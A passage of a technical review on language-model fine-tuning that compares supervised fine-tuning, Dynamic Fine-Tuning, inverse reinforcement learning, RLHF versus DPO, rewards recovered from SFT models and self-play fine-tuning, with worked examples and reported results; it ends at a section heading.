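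Restoring the factor for whole responses makes the signal vanish, as one of their experiments shows. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.92% on five maths benchmarks before training. Weighting each solution by its full probability left the average at 15.75%, whereas weighting each token separately raised it to 31.58%. In the 200-token example, the whole response would have a weight of e⁻¹⁰⁰, and a typical token would have a weight of about 0.61.

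The main experiments used 100,000 worked maths solutions and five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. DFT beat SFT on all five, by 1.4 to 13.6 percentage points on average. On AIME 2024, a hard competition, SFT lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 6.68% to 2.48%, while DFT raised it to 8.56%. Factual questions gave the opposite result. On Natural Questions, a set of real users' queries, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62% and DFT lowered it to 30.14%.

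These scores measure correct answers, not closeness to the demonstrations. Wu and colleagues also examined the probabilities the trained models gave to the demonstrated tokens. SFT raised them at all levels, especially the lowest. DFT raised some and lowered others, and the least likely tokens after training were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". Li, He and colleagues prove that a non-negative weight can never directly lower a demonstrated token's logit, so these falls must come from updates for other tokens that use the same parameters. DFT can therefore improve a model's maths while making it less likely to reproduce the demonstrated text. Even with unlimited data it wouldn't recover the 70/30 demonstrator, because it maximises the average probability of the demonstrated token, which is highest when the model always gives A.

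### Conflicting results for Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, argue that DFT tends to drift. It gives more weight to text that the model already finds likely, which makes that text likelier still and increases its weight again. Their method, ASFT, adds a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one. This is the reverse of the direction in RLHF, and it mainly penalises the model for losing behaviour it used to have. After training on 10,000 medical questions, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 42.03% with ASFT and 29.19% with DFT, compared with 31.38% before training. (The paper also gives 25.97% for DFT in a second comparison with the same starting model.)

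They also prove that DFT maximises a tighter lower bound on expected reward than SFT does. This is weak support for DFT, because neither bound, as they state it, can exceed zero, and expected reward can't be negative.

Gan and colleagues tested DFT and ASFT on six maths benchmarks. DFT beat ASFT on five of the six with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but ASFT beat DFT on five of the six with the 7B version. With LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, DFT and SFT each lowered the model's scores on five of the six. Wu and colleagues had found gains from DFT and SFT with LLaMA-3.2-3B, but they started from the version without instruction training, which could solve almost none of the problems, so its scores could hardly fall.

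Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, offer an explanation for much of the disagreement. They compared SFT, which maximises the log probability of each demonstrated token, with an objective that maximises the probability itself and has the same gradient as DFT. They propose that the better choice depends on how well the model already predicts the demonstrations. The table shows percentage accuracy from several of these studies.

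| Study | Model and task | Before | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, code | 62.2 | 54.9 | 67.7 |
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B, medicine, 10,000 examples | 31.38 | 33.37 | 29.19 |
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B, medicine, 100,000 examples | 31.38 | 35.71 | 38.06 |
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B, code | 20.3 | 26.4 | 19.8 |
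| Li, He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base, maths | 22.01 | 20.00 | 34.66 |
| Li, He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base, code | 39.70 | 45.72 | 40.04 |
| Li, Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, unfamiliar puzzles | 0.00 | 35.20 | 0.00 |

Li, Qiu and colleagues found that the DFT-like objective beat SFT in maths, roughly matched it in medicine and taught the models nothing useful on puzzles that used lettering drawn with text characters. Before training, the models' average probability for a demonstrated token was about 0.8 in maths, 0.5 in medicine and 0.01 in the puzzles. At a probability of 0.01, the objective's gradient is a hundredth the size of SFT's, so the problem of a vanishing signal recurs even for single tokens.

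They also tried ordinary SFT that skips tokens with a probability below 0.2. It averaged 38.16% in maths on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, slightly better than the 36.51% for the DFT-like objective. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from ignoring unlikely tokens, and it doesn't depend on viewing SFT as a flawed form of reinforcement learning.

Some results don't fit this explanation. Li, He and colleagues trained three models on code, and DFT beat SFT only on the one that was weakest at code before training. (Their SFT used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole model.) The LLaMA-2 medical results reversed between 10,000 and 100,000 examples, so the amount of data matters as well as the starting model.

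### Reward variance and training speed

Training can also be slow with rewards other than exact match. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the variance of the reward across responses sampled from the model for the same prompt. If likely responses all receive similar rewards, the variance is low and training does little to favour one over another.

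Their first theorem covers language models that choose tokens through a softmax function, with bounded rewards and an optional KL penalty. It assumes training follows the exact gradient in infinitesimal steps. The time needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a fixed amount is then at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by 10. The constant depends on the size of the increase, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how strongly the model's logits respond to its parameters. Because this is a lower bound, high variance doesn't guarantee fast training.

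An exact-match reward has variance V = p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the policy produces the demonstration. If the demonstration for every prompt has a log-probability of −100, V^(−1/3) is about 3 × 10¹⁴. The one-parameter model takes far longer than that, which is consistent with V^(−1/3) being a lower bound.

The second theorem assumes a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for every response to every prompt. For any starting policy, some reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly, yet training on it takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward. Another reward model ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives one response y, which has a high true reward, a much higher reward than everything else. Training on this model raises the true reward in time at most proportional to 1/π(y). A large bonus on a single good demonstration has the same form, and the 1/π(y)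 matches the growth in the one-parameter example. The guarantee is useful for a response that the policy gives one time in a hundred, but not for one with a log-probability of −100.

Razin and colleagues tested these predictions on Pythia-2.8B, a language model they had first trained with SFT. They used a strong existing reward model in place of human judgement to define the true reward. They trained five other reward models on its preferences and made a sixth by compressing the true reward so that it kept every ranking but separated responses less. After one pass through the prompts, variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the training reward and at 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. Accuracy on the language model's own responses correlated at −0.28 with the increase in the true reward. Six reward models are a small sample for estimating correlations, and the compressed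 one, which has perfect accuracy but the lowest variance, contributes to the negative correlation.

Still, the compressed reward clearly trained the policy more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned rewards raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the learned rewards stopped helping sooner and could lower the true reward. In another experiment with publicly available reward models, the best reward model depended on the language model being trained.

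### Which obstacles each method removes

A likelihood loss removes the need to search for the demonstration and avoids the tiny gradient, because the dataset supplies the response and the factor p disappears. It doesn't train the model on text that the model generated.

Replaying demonstrations during reinforcement learning means the model doesn't have to find them itself, but the effect on the gradient depends on the algorithm. SQIL, which replays demonstrations with a reward of 1, learns action values by regression, so the policy's small probability doesn't shrink the signal. A policy gradient method has to correct for the response coming from the expert instead of the model, and without that correction the update becomes SFT. With one demonstration per prompt, the correction multiplies the demonstration's gradient by p, the model's probability of producing it, so the signal vanishes again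 when p is small.

Gan and colleagues' Group Fine-Tuning (GFT) uses DFT's weights only for unlikely tokens. It trains on a group of eight responses to each prompt, normally one demonstration, three answers from a larger model and four from the model being trained. GFT therefore needs a way to score responses, such as checking the solution to a maths problem. It subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

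Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained with different mixtures of supplied answers and its own, and accuracy was averaged over three benchmarks. Eight supplied answers gave 24.84%, eight of the model's own gave 30.84%, and two supplied answers with six of its own gave 45.59%. Supplied answers alone may have done so badly because, if all eight answers are correct, they get the same score and subtracting the average leaves no signal. In a mixed group, the model's own answers can make the scores differ, and the supplied ones make it likely that at least one answer is correct.

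Rewards for single tokens can also provide a signal before the model completes a demonstration. Suppose the model writes its own response and receives a reward of 1 for each token until it first departs from the demonstrated text. If each token in the 200-token example has a probability of 0.61, the model initially receives about 1.5 on average. It can learn the opening tokens first and then reach later ones more often. It receives nothing after a departure, so these rewards don't teach it to recover.

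Starting from an SFT model makes demonstrations easier to sample, but often not by enough. Raising a demonstration's log-probability from −100 to −20 still leaves the model producing it only about once in 500 million attempts. To produce a particular 200-token response once in a thousand attempts, the model would need to give each token a probability of about 97% on average. Starting from SFT is more useful when the reward accepts any response with the right final answer, because many different responses then receive it.

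## When learning a reward and optimising it equals maximum likelihood

A developer who rewards exact matches or correct answers chooses the reward before training starts. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead fits a reward to the demonstrations, then trains a policy on that reward. Maximum likelihood fits the policy directly to the demonstrations, without a reward. IRL and maximum likelihood have the same solution under conditions that text generation largely satisfies.

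### The reward under which the expert does best

Consider runs with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, and a learner that earns an entropy bonus with weight β. For any reward r, let J*(r) be the highest total of expected reward and entropy bonus that a policy can reach. Entropy-regularised IRL chooses the reward that minimises

L(r) = J*(r) − (the average total reward of the demonstrations under r).

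This is a min-max problem, because J*(r) is a maximum over policies. For each candidate reward, the learner finds the best policy, and the developer keeps the reward under which the expert's performance is closest to that policy's. Setting every reward to zero is no longer a trivial solution, because the entropy bonus then makes random behaviour the only optimum.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance driven on a motorway or the number of lane changes. If the weight on one feature rises slightly, J*(r) rises in proportion to the amount of that feature in the soft-optimal policy's runs. The slope of L is therefore

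(the feature's expected total under the soft-optimal policy) − (its average total in the demonstrations).

If the expert drives 8 km on the motorway and the learner drives 5 km, gradient descent raises the reward for motorway driving. It stops when the learner's expected total for every feature equals the expert's. L is convex in the reward, so the descent can't get stuck at a poor local minimum. The match can fail if the developer limits the size of the weights. It can also fail if the expert always does the same thing, because then no finite weight is large enough.

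Each step of this descent requires finding the best policy for the current reward, which takes a lot of computation. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, avoid this by alternating one policy improvement with one reward update. For linear rewards, they prove that the method approaches the maximum likelihood solution. For nonlinear rewards such as neural networks, they prove only that it approaches a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best reward.

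Maximum likelihood estimation of the reward is also related to an older problem, finding the most random policy that matches the expert's average features. When the reward is linear in the features, the two problems are duals, so solving either gives the same policy. The reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers on the matching constraints.

Economists derive the same model of behaviour by assuming instead that a person adds a private random shock to the value of each action and then takes the action with the highest total. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, an outside observer sees soft-optimal choices.

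### From matching features to matching occupancy

A learner can match a demonstrator's features without matching its behaviour. Suppose the demonstrator answers a professor's email with a formal apology 70% of the time, a casual apology 10% of the time and no apology 20% of the time. If the only feature is whether the answer apologises, the learner must apologise 80% of the time to match the demonstrator. But both kinds of apology earn the same reward, so the soft-optimal policy gives each 40% of the time.

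If every state-action pair has its own feature, matching all the features is the same as matching the occupancy measure. This is why IRL with an unrestricted reward reproduces the expert's occupancy exactly, as Ho and Ermon showed. They also showed that when the developer penalises some rewards, the resulting policy minimises a distance between its occupancy and the expert's, minus the entropy bonus. The form of the penalty determines which distance. With no penalty, the distance is infinite for any mismatch.

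For GAIL, their practical method, Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that produces the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the sum of the KL divergences from the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures to their average. A classifier can estimate this divergence from samples. Because the divergence is finite, the entropy bonus can outweigh a small mismatch. In a one-step problem where the expert chooses between two actions 80% and 20% of the time, an entropy weight of 0.1 makes the optimal learner choose them 76% and 24% of the time. GAIL's objective therefore recovers a randomising expert exactly only if the entropy weight is zero or the expert is as random as possible.

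### Two routes to the same policy

Take the demonstrator who gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30%. Fix the reward of B at 0, let the reward of A be θ, and set β to 1. The soft-optimal policy gives A with probability σ(θ), and J* is log(1 + e^θ), so IRL minimises

L(θ) = log(1 + e^θ) − 0.7θ.

The slope is σ(θ) − 0.7, which is zero at θ = 0.85. The trained policy gives A 70% of the time.

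Maximum likelihood minimises −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), where q is the probability of A, and this also gives q = 0.7. Substituting σ(θ) for q gives L(θ), so the two losses are equal for every θ, not only at the minimum.

Without the entropy bonus, the optimal policy for this reward would always answer A. The argument also holds if a KL penalty replaces the entropy bonus, because a KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus an extra reward of β log π_ref. If the reference policy gives A 30% of the time, the learned reward for A rises to 1.69 because it must also offset the reference policy's effect. The learned reward is again the log-ratio reward, up to a constant.

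Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the general result in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Each reward in the chosen class has one soft-optimal policy, so the class of rewards defines a class of policies. With unlimited data, min-max IRL over the rewards is equivalent to maximum likelihood over those policies. The equivalence also holds with a finite dataset if transitions are deterministic.

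The proof starts from the formula for a soft-optimal policy, β log π_r(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. Summing along a recorded run cancels most of the values and leaves

−β Σ log π_r(a_t|s_t) = J*(r) − Σ r(s_t, a_t) + Σ δ_t.

The left side is the likelihood loss multiplied by β, and the first two terms on the right are the IRL loss. Each δ_t is the value of the state that came next minus the value expected before the transition. The δ_t average to zero over unlimited data, which gives the first equivalence. When each action has only one possible outcome, every δ_t is zero, which gives the second. Zeng, Hong and Garcia had derived the unlimited-data identity for discounted rewards.

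Appending a token is deterministic, but a language model's prompts usually come from a random sample, so the starting state is still random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the last difference, which comes from this randomness, disappears if J* averages over the prompts in the demonstrations. For ordinary text generation, the equivalence is therefore exact even with a finite dataset, provided the developer trains on those prompts.

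With unlimited data, min-max IRL therefore has the same guarantee as behavioural cloning. It recovers the expert's policy if some reward in the class has that policy as its soft optimum. If none does, both methods return the same closest available policy, measured by the KL divergence from the expert's distribution over runs to the learner's.

The theorem also has a version that starts from policies. For any class of policies with bounded log-probabilities, a developer can use the functions β log π(a|s) as the rewards. Every state then has a soft value of zero, so there are no surprises even when transitions are random, and IRL is equivalent to behavioural cloning on any dataset. IRL therefore differs from cloning only if its rewards define a different set of policies. It has the advantage when a simple reward explains complicated behaviour, while cloning does when the behaviour is easy to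 describe but no reward in the class produces it.

### Luck in the demonstrations

When transitions are random, the two procedures can give different results on a finite dataset. Suppose a driver at a junction chooses between a lane that always reaches the main road and a bridge that reaches it half the time and otherwise leads into a ditch. The only reward is θ for reaching the main road, and β is 1. The expert takes each route half the time. In ten recorded drives, five use the lane and five use the bridge, but four of the five bridge crossings reach the main road. Four or more successes in five crossings occur about one time in five.

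Maximum likelihood uses only the expert's choices, so it gives the lane a probability of 50%. Min-max IRL matches the share of drives that reached the main road, which was 90%. To reach it that often, the learner must take the lane 80% of the time. The share was this high because the expert was lucky, but min-max IRL fits it as if it reflected the expert's goals. With more recordings, the share falls towards 75% and both procedures recover the 50% probability.

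With random transitions, the maximum likelihood loss can be non-convex in the reward, whereas the IRL loss is always convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a two-step problem in which two rewards have likelihood losses of 1.29 and 1.48, but the reward halfway between them has a loss of 1.64, so an optimiser moving straight from the worse reward to the better one would first have to increase the loss. The paper leaves open whether any method for random transitions can be both statistically optimal and practical to compute.

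### The equivalence for preference data

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives a parallel result for learning from comparisons instead of demonstrations. It compares two ways of using a dataset of preferred and rejected responses. RLHF fits a reward model to the comparisons and then finds the soft-optimal policy for that reward. A direct method treats the policy's own log-probability for a response as that response's reward and fits the policy to the comparisons in one step.

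They prove that both methods return the same policy if three conditions hold:

- both optimisations are exact;
- training uses an entropy bonus of weight 1 and no reference policy;
- the reward models can express exactly the functions that the policies' log-probabilities can express.

Reward learning and direct policy fitting minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so the fitted reward is log π, where π is the directly fitted policy. The soft-optimal policy for that reward is proportional to exp(log π), which is π itself, so both methods give the same policy. This doesn't depend on how many comparisons the dataset contains or which responses they cover.

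A second theorem adds a reference policy. The direct method then becomes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the log-ratio between the policy and the reference as the reward. This theorem also requires the policy class to contain the best possible solutions.

Both theorems concern the likelihood of the comparisons, so neither implies that RLHF imitates demonstrations. If people prefer A to B 70% of the time, the policy trained without a reference policy makes A 7/3 times as likely as B, even if every demonstrator wrote B.

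### Why reinforcement learning can still do better

In practice the two-stage method often performs better. Swamy and colleagues tested this on summaries of forum posts, using Pythia language models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the policies and reward models on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model. They ran DPO on the human comparisons for the offline version. For the online, two-stage version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the learned reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher across several dataset sizes.

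This is puzzling because the reward model was trained on only the same comparisons, so the new samples added no human judgements. Further tests counted against several explanations. Both versions used the same kind of penalty for departing from the starting model. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples make the optimisation easier. Online training also improved the offline policy when all the comparisons came from a single model, so the improvement didn't require a diverse dataset.

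Reward models that scored a summary as a whole predicted held-out comparisons better than models that had to score it by adding up token log-probabilities, even though both used the same underlying network. The whole-summary models were also better at picking the best of many samples.

Swamy and colleagues conclude that checking a summary is simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a reward function only has to check that a path reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while a policy has to give the right direction in every cell. If training needs less data to find simple functions, fitting the reward first limits the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. They prove that RLHF is equivalent to maximum likelihood over this smaller set if the policy class can represent the optimum exactly and the simple rewards include the resulting policy's log-probabilities.

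If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when checking a summary is as hard as writing one. Two experiments tested this. With two-word summaries, online training raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point. In the other experiment, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a particular human summary, so predicting the reward would require knowing that summary. Online training did not improve the score, but a second pass of offline training raised it slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

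These results are consistent with the explanation but don't rule out others. Two-word summaries also limit how much one policy can outperform another, and they reduce the difference between scoring tokens and scoring whole responses. The theorem's third condition was only approximately true, since replacing a network's output layer changes which functions it can express. The prediction that the gap disappears with unlimited data remains untested, because the gap stayed roughly constant over the range of data in the experiments.

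A preference for simple rewards helps imitation only if the demonstrator's behaviour is close to optimal for one of them. A demonstrator with arbitrary habits, such as always opening with the same phrase, may be easier to imitate by cloning the behaviour directly than by learning a reward.

### Supervised fine-tuning as inverse Q-learning

The equivalence also works in reverse, so that a developer can read a reward out of a model after SFT. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, start from inverse soft Q-learning, which fits action values to demonstrations and derives both a policy and a reward from them. They treat a language model's logits as the action values Q, with V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)). Without discounting or a penalty on the reward, the method maximises the demonstrations' average of

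Σ [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_{t+1})] − V(s_0).

Each bracket is the reward that Q implies for one token. Adding and subtracting V(s_t) turns it into log π(a_t|s_t) + V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1}). When we sum over a response, the values cancel except for V(s_0), which the last term removes, and the final value, which is zero by convention. This leaves the sum of log π(a_t|s_t), which is the SFT objective.

This is the negative of the IRL loss, written in terms of Q instead of r, so it is another case of the same equivalence and gives SFT no new guarantee. It does yield a token-level reward, because log π_SFT(a|s) differs from the implied reward only by the potential-based shaping term V(s′) − V(s).

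Reinforcement learning on log π_SFT with an entropy bonus of weight 1 would return the SFT model, so any improvement has to come from changing that objective. Removing the entropy bonus makes it optimal to always give the single most likely response, which tends to be short because each extra token adds a negative log-probability.

Li, Vu and colleagues avoid this bias by subtracting the log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through SFT, so the reward for a token is log π_SFT − log π_half. This reward is positive for tokens that became more likely in the second half of training. They applied this method to four pretrained models, using the same 100,000 prompts for SFT, with demonstrations, and for reinforcement learning. In the table, AlpacaEval figures are win rates against the SFT model with GPT-4o as judge, where 50 means a tie, and MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10.

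| Model | AlpacaEval, with checkpoint | AlpacaEval, log π_SFT only | MT-Bench, SFT | MT-Bench, with checkpoint | MT-Bench, log π_SFT only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6 | 49.8 | 5.74 | 6.01 | 5.67 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3 | 46.6 | 6.83 | 7.29 | 6.59 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 61.0 | 44.5 | 5.23 | 5.65 | 5.14 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7 | 50.6 | 5.32 | 5.54 | 5.26 |

The reward that the derivation supports, log π_SFT, brought no clear gain on AlpacaEval and lowered every MT-Bench score. The gains came from the reward that compares the finished model with an earlier checkpoint, which favours moving further in the direction of SFT. Optimising that reward can make the policy favour an answer more strongly than the demonstrator does. Suppose the demonstrator answers A 60% of the time and B otherwise, and the model answers A 50% of the time at the halfway checkpoint and 60% when finished.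 The reward is then 0.18 for A and −0.22 for B. The KL penalty in these experiments had a weight of only 0.00001, so the optimal policy would almost always answer A. A higher win rate therefore shows that the judge preferred the new responses, but doesn't show that they were closer to the demonstrations.

Giving the reward token by token usually worked better than giving the same total at the end of the response. The difference was largest for Mistral, whose AlpacaEval win rate was 61.0 with token rewards and 46.6 without them.

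They also prove that the error in the learned reward is at most proportional to the mismatch between the policy's occupancy and the expert's. This bound requires a strongly convex penalty on rewards, whereas the link with SFT requires no penalty. The proof also assumes that the solution matches the expert's occupancy exactly. With such a penalty, an exact match is possible only if the solution is the reward that minimises the penalty, which doesn't depend on the expert. The bound therefore doesn't show that rewards recovered from SFT are accurate.

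### What the learned reward means

Demonstrations can't distinguish rewards that differ only by a shaping term, which is Φ(s) minus the expected Φ of the next state, for some function Φ of the state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend this result to continuous states and actions, where shaping terms are also the only changes to the reward that leave the soft-optimal policy the same in every state. For text, the soft-optimal policy depends only on the total reward of each complete response.

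This limits what we can learn from token rewards. In one example, Li, Vu and colleagues changed a correct overtime pay calculation to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the recovered reward was low at the wrong digit. This could help find errors, but a reward that applied the same penalty only at the end of the response would explain the demonstrations equally well. The penalty's location comes from the choice to use log-probabilities as rewards, not from the demonstrations.

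The ambiguity matters more when the transitions change. Suppose the bridge now always leads to the main road and the lane always leads to the ditch. The expert's true reward is 2 for being on the main road and 0 otherwise, and β is 1. A soft-optimal expert takes the bridge 88% of the time. The true reward produces this policy, but a learner could also reproduce it with a reward of log 0.88 = −0.13 for choosing the bridge, log 0.12 = −2.13 for choosing the lane, and 0 afterwards.

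Then roadworks swap where the bridge and the lane lead. Under the true reward, the soft-optimal policy takes the lane 88% of the time. Under the learned reward, it still takes the bridge, which now leads to the ditch, 88% of the time, because that reward attached the value of the destination to the action that used to lead there.

A language model that only writes a single response can't fail in this way, because the rule for appending tokens never changes. But if users or software tools supply part of the text, their behaviour is part of the transition rule, so a reward learned from conversations with one group of users may favour the wrong actions with another.

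### Narrowing the set of rewards

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) lists extra information that researchers use to narrow the candidate rewards: known structure in the environment, demonstrations from several environments, and other feedback such as comparisons.

The roadworks example shows how a second environment helps. Before the swap, the expert's choices imply that the bridge's own reward plus the value of the main road exceeds the lane's own reward plus the value of the ditch by 2. After the swap, they imply that the lane's own reward plus the value of the main road exceeds the bridge's own reward plus the value of the ditch by 2. Adding the two equations shows that the main road is worth 2 more than the ditch, and subtracting them shows that the bridge and the lane have equal own rewards. This rules out the reward that failed to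 transfer.

Comparisons narrow the set only if they separate values that the demonstrations combine. Comparing a whole drive over the bridge with a whole drive along the lane would again give a difference of 2. The value of the destination could be isolated by asking someone to compare starting on the main road with starting in the ditch.

Researchers have also tried to avoid choosing a single reward by estimating every reward under which the expert is optimal. Lazzati and colleagues find this criterion too strict. In their example, the true rewards are 1 for a muffin, 0.99 for a cake and −1 for a bad vegetable soup, and the expert always eats the muffin. A learned reward that swaps the values of the muffin and the cake is nearly right, but the criterion rejects it because the muffin is no longer optimal. They propose measuring how far the expert falls short of the optimum under each reward,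 which is 0.01 here, and accepting the reward if this shortfall is below a threshold.

A small shortfall doesn't make a reward safe to optimise. Another reward gives 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup. The expert's shortfall is again 0.01, but the best policy for this reward is to eat the soup every time. Maximum likelihood can't distinguish the two rewards either, because the demonstrations contain only muffins and, with β = 1, both rewards give the muffin a probability of 47%.

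### When a policy trained on the learned reward is good enough

To use the learned reward safely, a developer needs to know how it scores the policies that training might produce, as well as how it scores the expert. Assume that the expert is optimal for the true reward and that training finds a policy whose return is within η of the best under the learned reward. For each policy, let the error be its true return minus its return under the learned reward. The expert's return under the learned reward is at most η above the trained policy's, so

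(loss in true return) ≤ η + (the expert's error) − (the trained policy's error).

If the error is between −ε and ε for both policies, the trained policy is within η + 2ε of optimal. An error that is the same for both cancels, so adding a constant to the total reward of every run does no harm. In the soup example, the expert's error is 0.01 and the trained policy's is −2, so the bound says the loss is at most 2.01, and the actual loss is 2.

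The bound also shows why an ambiguous reward can be good enough for imitation. If the trained policy has the same occupancy measure as the expert, the two errors cancel, however wrong the learned reward is about behaviour that neither policy shows. But if a developer optimises the reward harder or uses it in a new environment, the occupancy measures may no longer match, and the reward then needs to be accurate for the new behaviour too.

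## Language-model rewards learned by comparing demonstrations with model outputs

Refitting a learned reward on the policy's latest answers is one way to keep it accurate as the policy changes. Several methods do this for language models without human comparisons of answers. The developer samples the model's answers to prompts that have demonstrations, then fits a reward to score the demonstrations above those answers, on the assumption that the demonstrations are better. The developer then trains the model on that reward and repeats the process with its new answers.

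Some of these labels are wrong, because the model's answer may be as good as the demonstration. With unlimited data, these errors don't harm imitation. If the model gives an answer as often as the demonstrator does, that answer appears equally often among the demonstrations and the model outputs, so its labels cancel out.

### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning. It starts from a model that has already had SFT on the demonstrations. Each round then has three steps:

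1. The current model, π_t, writes an answer y′ to the prompt x of each demonstration y.
2. The developer trains a new model π to minimise the average of ℓ(z) = log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = β log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − β log(π(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x)).
3. The new model replaces π_t and writes the answers for the next round.

The loss falls as z grows, which happens when the new model makes the demonstration more likely relative to the old model's answer. This is the DPO loss with the demonstration as the preferred response and a newly sampled model answer as the rejected one.

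The formula combines fitting a reward and training on it into one step. A developer could do these separately by fitting a reward f that is high for demonstrations and low for the model's answers, then training on f with a KL penalty of strength β for departing from π_t. The optimal policy would be proportional to π_t · exp(f/β). If the developer allows only rewards of the form β log(π/π_t), where π is a policy, the optimal policy is π, so fitting the reward also produces the policy.

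In one example, the prompt is a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstrated answer starts with a disclaimer about not having current data, then names buses. The SFT model gave apparently invented percentages, including 55% of commuters travelling by car. After one round of SPIN, the model's answer opened with a similar disclaimer and contained no percentages.

### When SPIN has nothing left to gain

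Chen and colleagues' main theorem allows any loss ℓ that is convex, never increases and has a negative slope at zero. It also assumes that some model in the class has exactly the demonstrator's distribution. The theorem has two directions:

- If π_t already has the demonstrator's distribution, leaving the model unchanged minimises the loss, for every β.
- If π_t has a different distribution, there is some β for which leaving the model unchanged does not minimise the loss.

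A model that already matches the demonstrations can't lower its expected loss by changing. Its answers and the demonstrations come from the same distribution, so each value of z is as likely as its negative. Because ℓ is convex, the average of ℓ(z) and ℓ(−z) is at least ℓ(0), which is the loss if the model doesn't change.

If the old model's distribution differs from the demonstrator's, switching directly to the demonstrator's distribution makes the average of z equal to β times the sum of the two KL divergences between them, one in each direction. When β is small, the loss is close to ℓ(0) plus the slope of ℓ at zero times this positive average, so it is below ℓ(0).

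This argument holds only when β is small, and the developer may use a larger β. If the class also contains models only slightly closer to the demonstrator than π_t is, a small step towards the demonstrator lowers the loss for any positive β.

### Whether training reaches that point

The theorem identifies where training can stop, but training might never get there. With the logistic loss, Chen and colleagues derive the exact result of each round:

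π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · (π_E(y|x)/π_t(y|x))^(1/β).

In this example, the demonstrator gives answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, and the model initially gives A 30% of the time. Each round multiplies the difference between the model's log-odds and the demonstrator's by 1 − 1/β. The table shows how often the model gives A.

| β | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 50% | 60% | 65% |
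| 1 | 30% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 93% | 30% | 93% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 97% | 5% | 99.9% |

The optimality theorem holds in every row, but training converges only when β is above 0.5. Below 0.5, each round overshoots by more than the last. Chen and colleagues write that the update formula confirms convergence. That claim is too strong, although they do recommend raising β as the model approaches the demonstrator.

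Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that, when β is at least 1, each round multiplies the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the model by at most 1 − 1/β. With β = 2, the divergence at least halves each round. The proof assumes that every round finds the exact minimum with unlimited data, and that the model class contains the result.

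They also describe SPIN as a game of the same kind as GAIL, in which one player chooses a reward that favours the demonstrations and the other chooses a policy. With a linear loss, ℓ(z) = −z, and rewards between −R and R, the demonstrator's largest possible lead over the model in expected reward is 2R times the total variation distance between them, so minimising this lead also minimises the distance. The same distance limits differences in return. For the 70/30 demonstrator and the 30/70 model, the distance is 0.4, so with R = 1 the largest lead is 0.8.

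This interpretation needs the limit R, which SPIN doesn't impose. Without it, the reward player can increase the demonstrations' lead over the model's outputs indefinitely, even if the two differ only slightly. Chen and colleagues chose the logistic loss partly to stop such values from growing too large.

Li, Zhang and colleagues show that in the linear game with bounded rewards, the duality gap after K rounds is at most proportional to R²/√K. This gap measures how far the players are from equilibrium. If the reward can be any function within the allowed bounds, the gap is at least 2R times the total variation distance between the demonstrator and the average policy. That distance is therefore at most proportional to R/√K, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

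The bound covers the average policy, which picks one of the K models at random for each answer, but not the last model, which developers normally keep. The analysis also uses exact averages over the demonstrator's answers, so it bounds the error from stopping after finitely many rounds but not the error from having finitely many demonstrations.

### What SPIN achieved

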